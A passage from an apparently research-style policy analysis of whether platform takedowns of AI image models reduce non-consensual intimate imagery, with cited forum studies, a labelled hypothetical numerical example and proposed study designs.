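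People who use these models seem to notice when one disappears. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts from another part of 4chan. In July 2025, one user complained that people had had to make new adapters privately since Civitai's ban, and that they couldn't find any for two celebrities. Mentions of models and tools rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. But the data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show whether the summer was unusual.

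They also found that Reddit posts mentioning a nudifier application fell sharply after its operator changed its terms in October 2025, although some users switched to competitors. The operator had reserved the right to end its rewards programme and cancel the credits users earned by recruiting others. This is better evidence for acting against a service than against a model, since the operator could take the credits back. However, the researchers measured how often people promoted the application, not how many images they made with it.

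After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, people downloaded the best-known copy only about half as often as they had downloaded the original. Some users may have given up, but others may have found different copies or moved to newer models, and most of them were probably doing nothing wrong.

### How a forum can grow while abuse falls

An invented example shows how the forum study and the piracy research could both be right. Suppose 1,000 people want to make NCII with a model. Of these, 700 are casual users who would each make five images a year, and 300 are committed users who would each make 100, for a total of 33,500 images a year.

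Now a hosting platform removes the model. The casual users don't know where else to look, and 60% of them give up. Only 5% of the committed users do. That leaves 280 casual and 285 committed users, who make

280 × 5 + 285 × 100 = 29,900 images

The number of abusers has fallen by 44%, but the number of images has fallen by only 11%, because most of the people who stopped weren't making many images.

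Suppose also that 100 of the committed users belonged to one forum before the removal, and 200 belong to it afterwards because its members share copies of the model. If each member posts as often as before, posts on the forum double. A researcher who counted only those posts would think abuse had risen, even though 435 people had stopped.

The result depends on what the remaining users do:

| | People making NCII | Images a year | Change in images |
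|---|---|---|---|
| Before the removal | 1,000 | 33,500 | |
| 60% of casual and 5% of committed users give up | 565 | 29,900 | −11% |
| The same, but each remaining committed user makes 20% more images | 565 | 35,600 | +6% |
| The same, but 50 of the remaining casual users become committed | 565 | 34,650 | +3% |
| Copies are easy to find, so 5% of casual users and no committed users give up | 965 | 33,325 | −0.5% |

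In this example, the benefit disappears if each remaining committed user makes about 13 more images a year, or if 38 of the 280 remaining casual users join the forum and become as active as its regulars. Casual users could become more involved in this way. Medeiros and colleagues followed 71 named 4chan users who took part in other ways before they began posting fake images, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who taught others how to make such images. Those 40 may already have been keen to learn, so the teaching didn't necessarily cause them to start posting.

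Counting victims also gives a different result from counting images. If each casual user targets one person and each committed user targets three, and nobody shares a target, the removal reduces the number of victims from 1,600 to 1,135, or by 29%. The reduction would be the same even if the committed users made 20% more images of the same people. The removal fully succeeds for a person whose former classmate gives up before making any images, regardless of what happens on the forum.

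Real communities seem to have a small committed core. Ghosh and colleagues found that 20% of the people who posted bounties on Civitai made about half of all requests, and that requests for deepfakes were even more concentrated. Cui and colleagues found that most people asking for images on 4chan lacked the skill to make them and relied on a few active producers, one of whom had posted 780 items.

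This makes the effect on casual users harder to predict. They may never have downloaded a model, so removing one won't affect them unless it also stops the person who makes images for them. That person probably has a copy already. However, relying on strangers is itself an obstacle. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of the 17,702 image requests in their data (about 0.4%) received an image in reply. Their software probably missed many replies, but most people who asked seem to have got nothing.

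Casual users can also use an application that makes the image for them. Wang and colleagues found that two companies offered 3,930 of the models in their dataset through hosted services. Taking a model off a hosting platform would not stop its use through these services. Losing an easy application would probably hinder most casual users more than losing a model file they would have struggled to run.

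Removing a model probably stops some casual users, especially if similar models and applications are hard to find. It probably has little effect on committed users, who make most of the images. The evidence falls well short of showing that takedowns never reduce abuse or that they reliably do.

### A study that could settle the question

A better study would follow many removals, with at least a year of data from before each one, and measure the number of new victims instead of the number of posts on one forum. It should also compare the removed models with similar models that stayed up for ordinary reasons, because comparing them with other AI models would account for the general growth of AI images. Including more removals would also help with the statistics. A placebo test like the one on 4chan needs at least 20 units to reach a p-value of 0.05, and 100 to reach 0.01.

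A randomized trial of takedowns would require platforms to leave some abusive models up as a comparison group, which they should not do. But platforms already remove models at different times, start sharing lists of removed files in different months, and miss some copies for weeks. Researchers could compare how much abuse followed fast and slow removals, or how much occurred before and after two platforms began sharing these lists. They would have to check that platforms hadn't acted fastest on the models that were already most popular.

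No single organisation has all the data:

| Who has the data | What they would need to share | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The platform that removed the model | Daily downloads before the removal, failed attempts to download it afterwards, and the file's hash | How many people wanted the model and how long they kept trying |
| Other hosting platforms | Uploads with the same hash, and their daily downloads | How many people moved to a copy |
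| Hosted services and applications | Weekly numbers of requests for sexual images of real people, including blocked ones | Whether people switched to a service |
| Hotlines and victim support services | Monthly numbers of new victims, and the model family where an image reveals it | Whether fewer people were abused |

The platforms could replace account names with random codes and let approved researchers analyse the records on a secure system. Researchers would not need the images or the victims' names. Victim counts would still be the least reliable data, because many people never discover that a fake image of them exists and others don't report it. A publicised takedown might also lead more victims to report abuse, which would make abuse seem to rise.

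Civitai and Hugging Face could run a smaller study now with records they may already hold. Civitai could count the weekly downloads of its models of real people before the 2025 ban, and Hugging Face could count those of the copies that users later uploaded there. If people downloaded the copies nearly as often as the originals, the ban did little to reduce access to those models. If the copies had a tenth as many downloads, most of the demand either stopped or went elsewhere, and records of failed searches and visits to other models would help the companies tell which.
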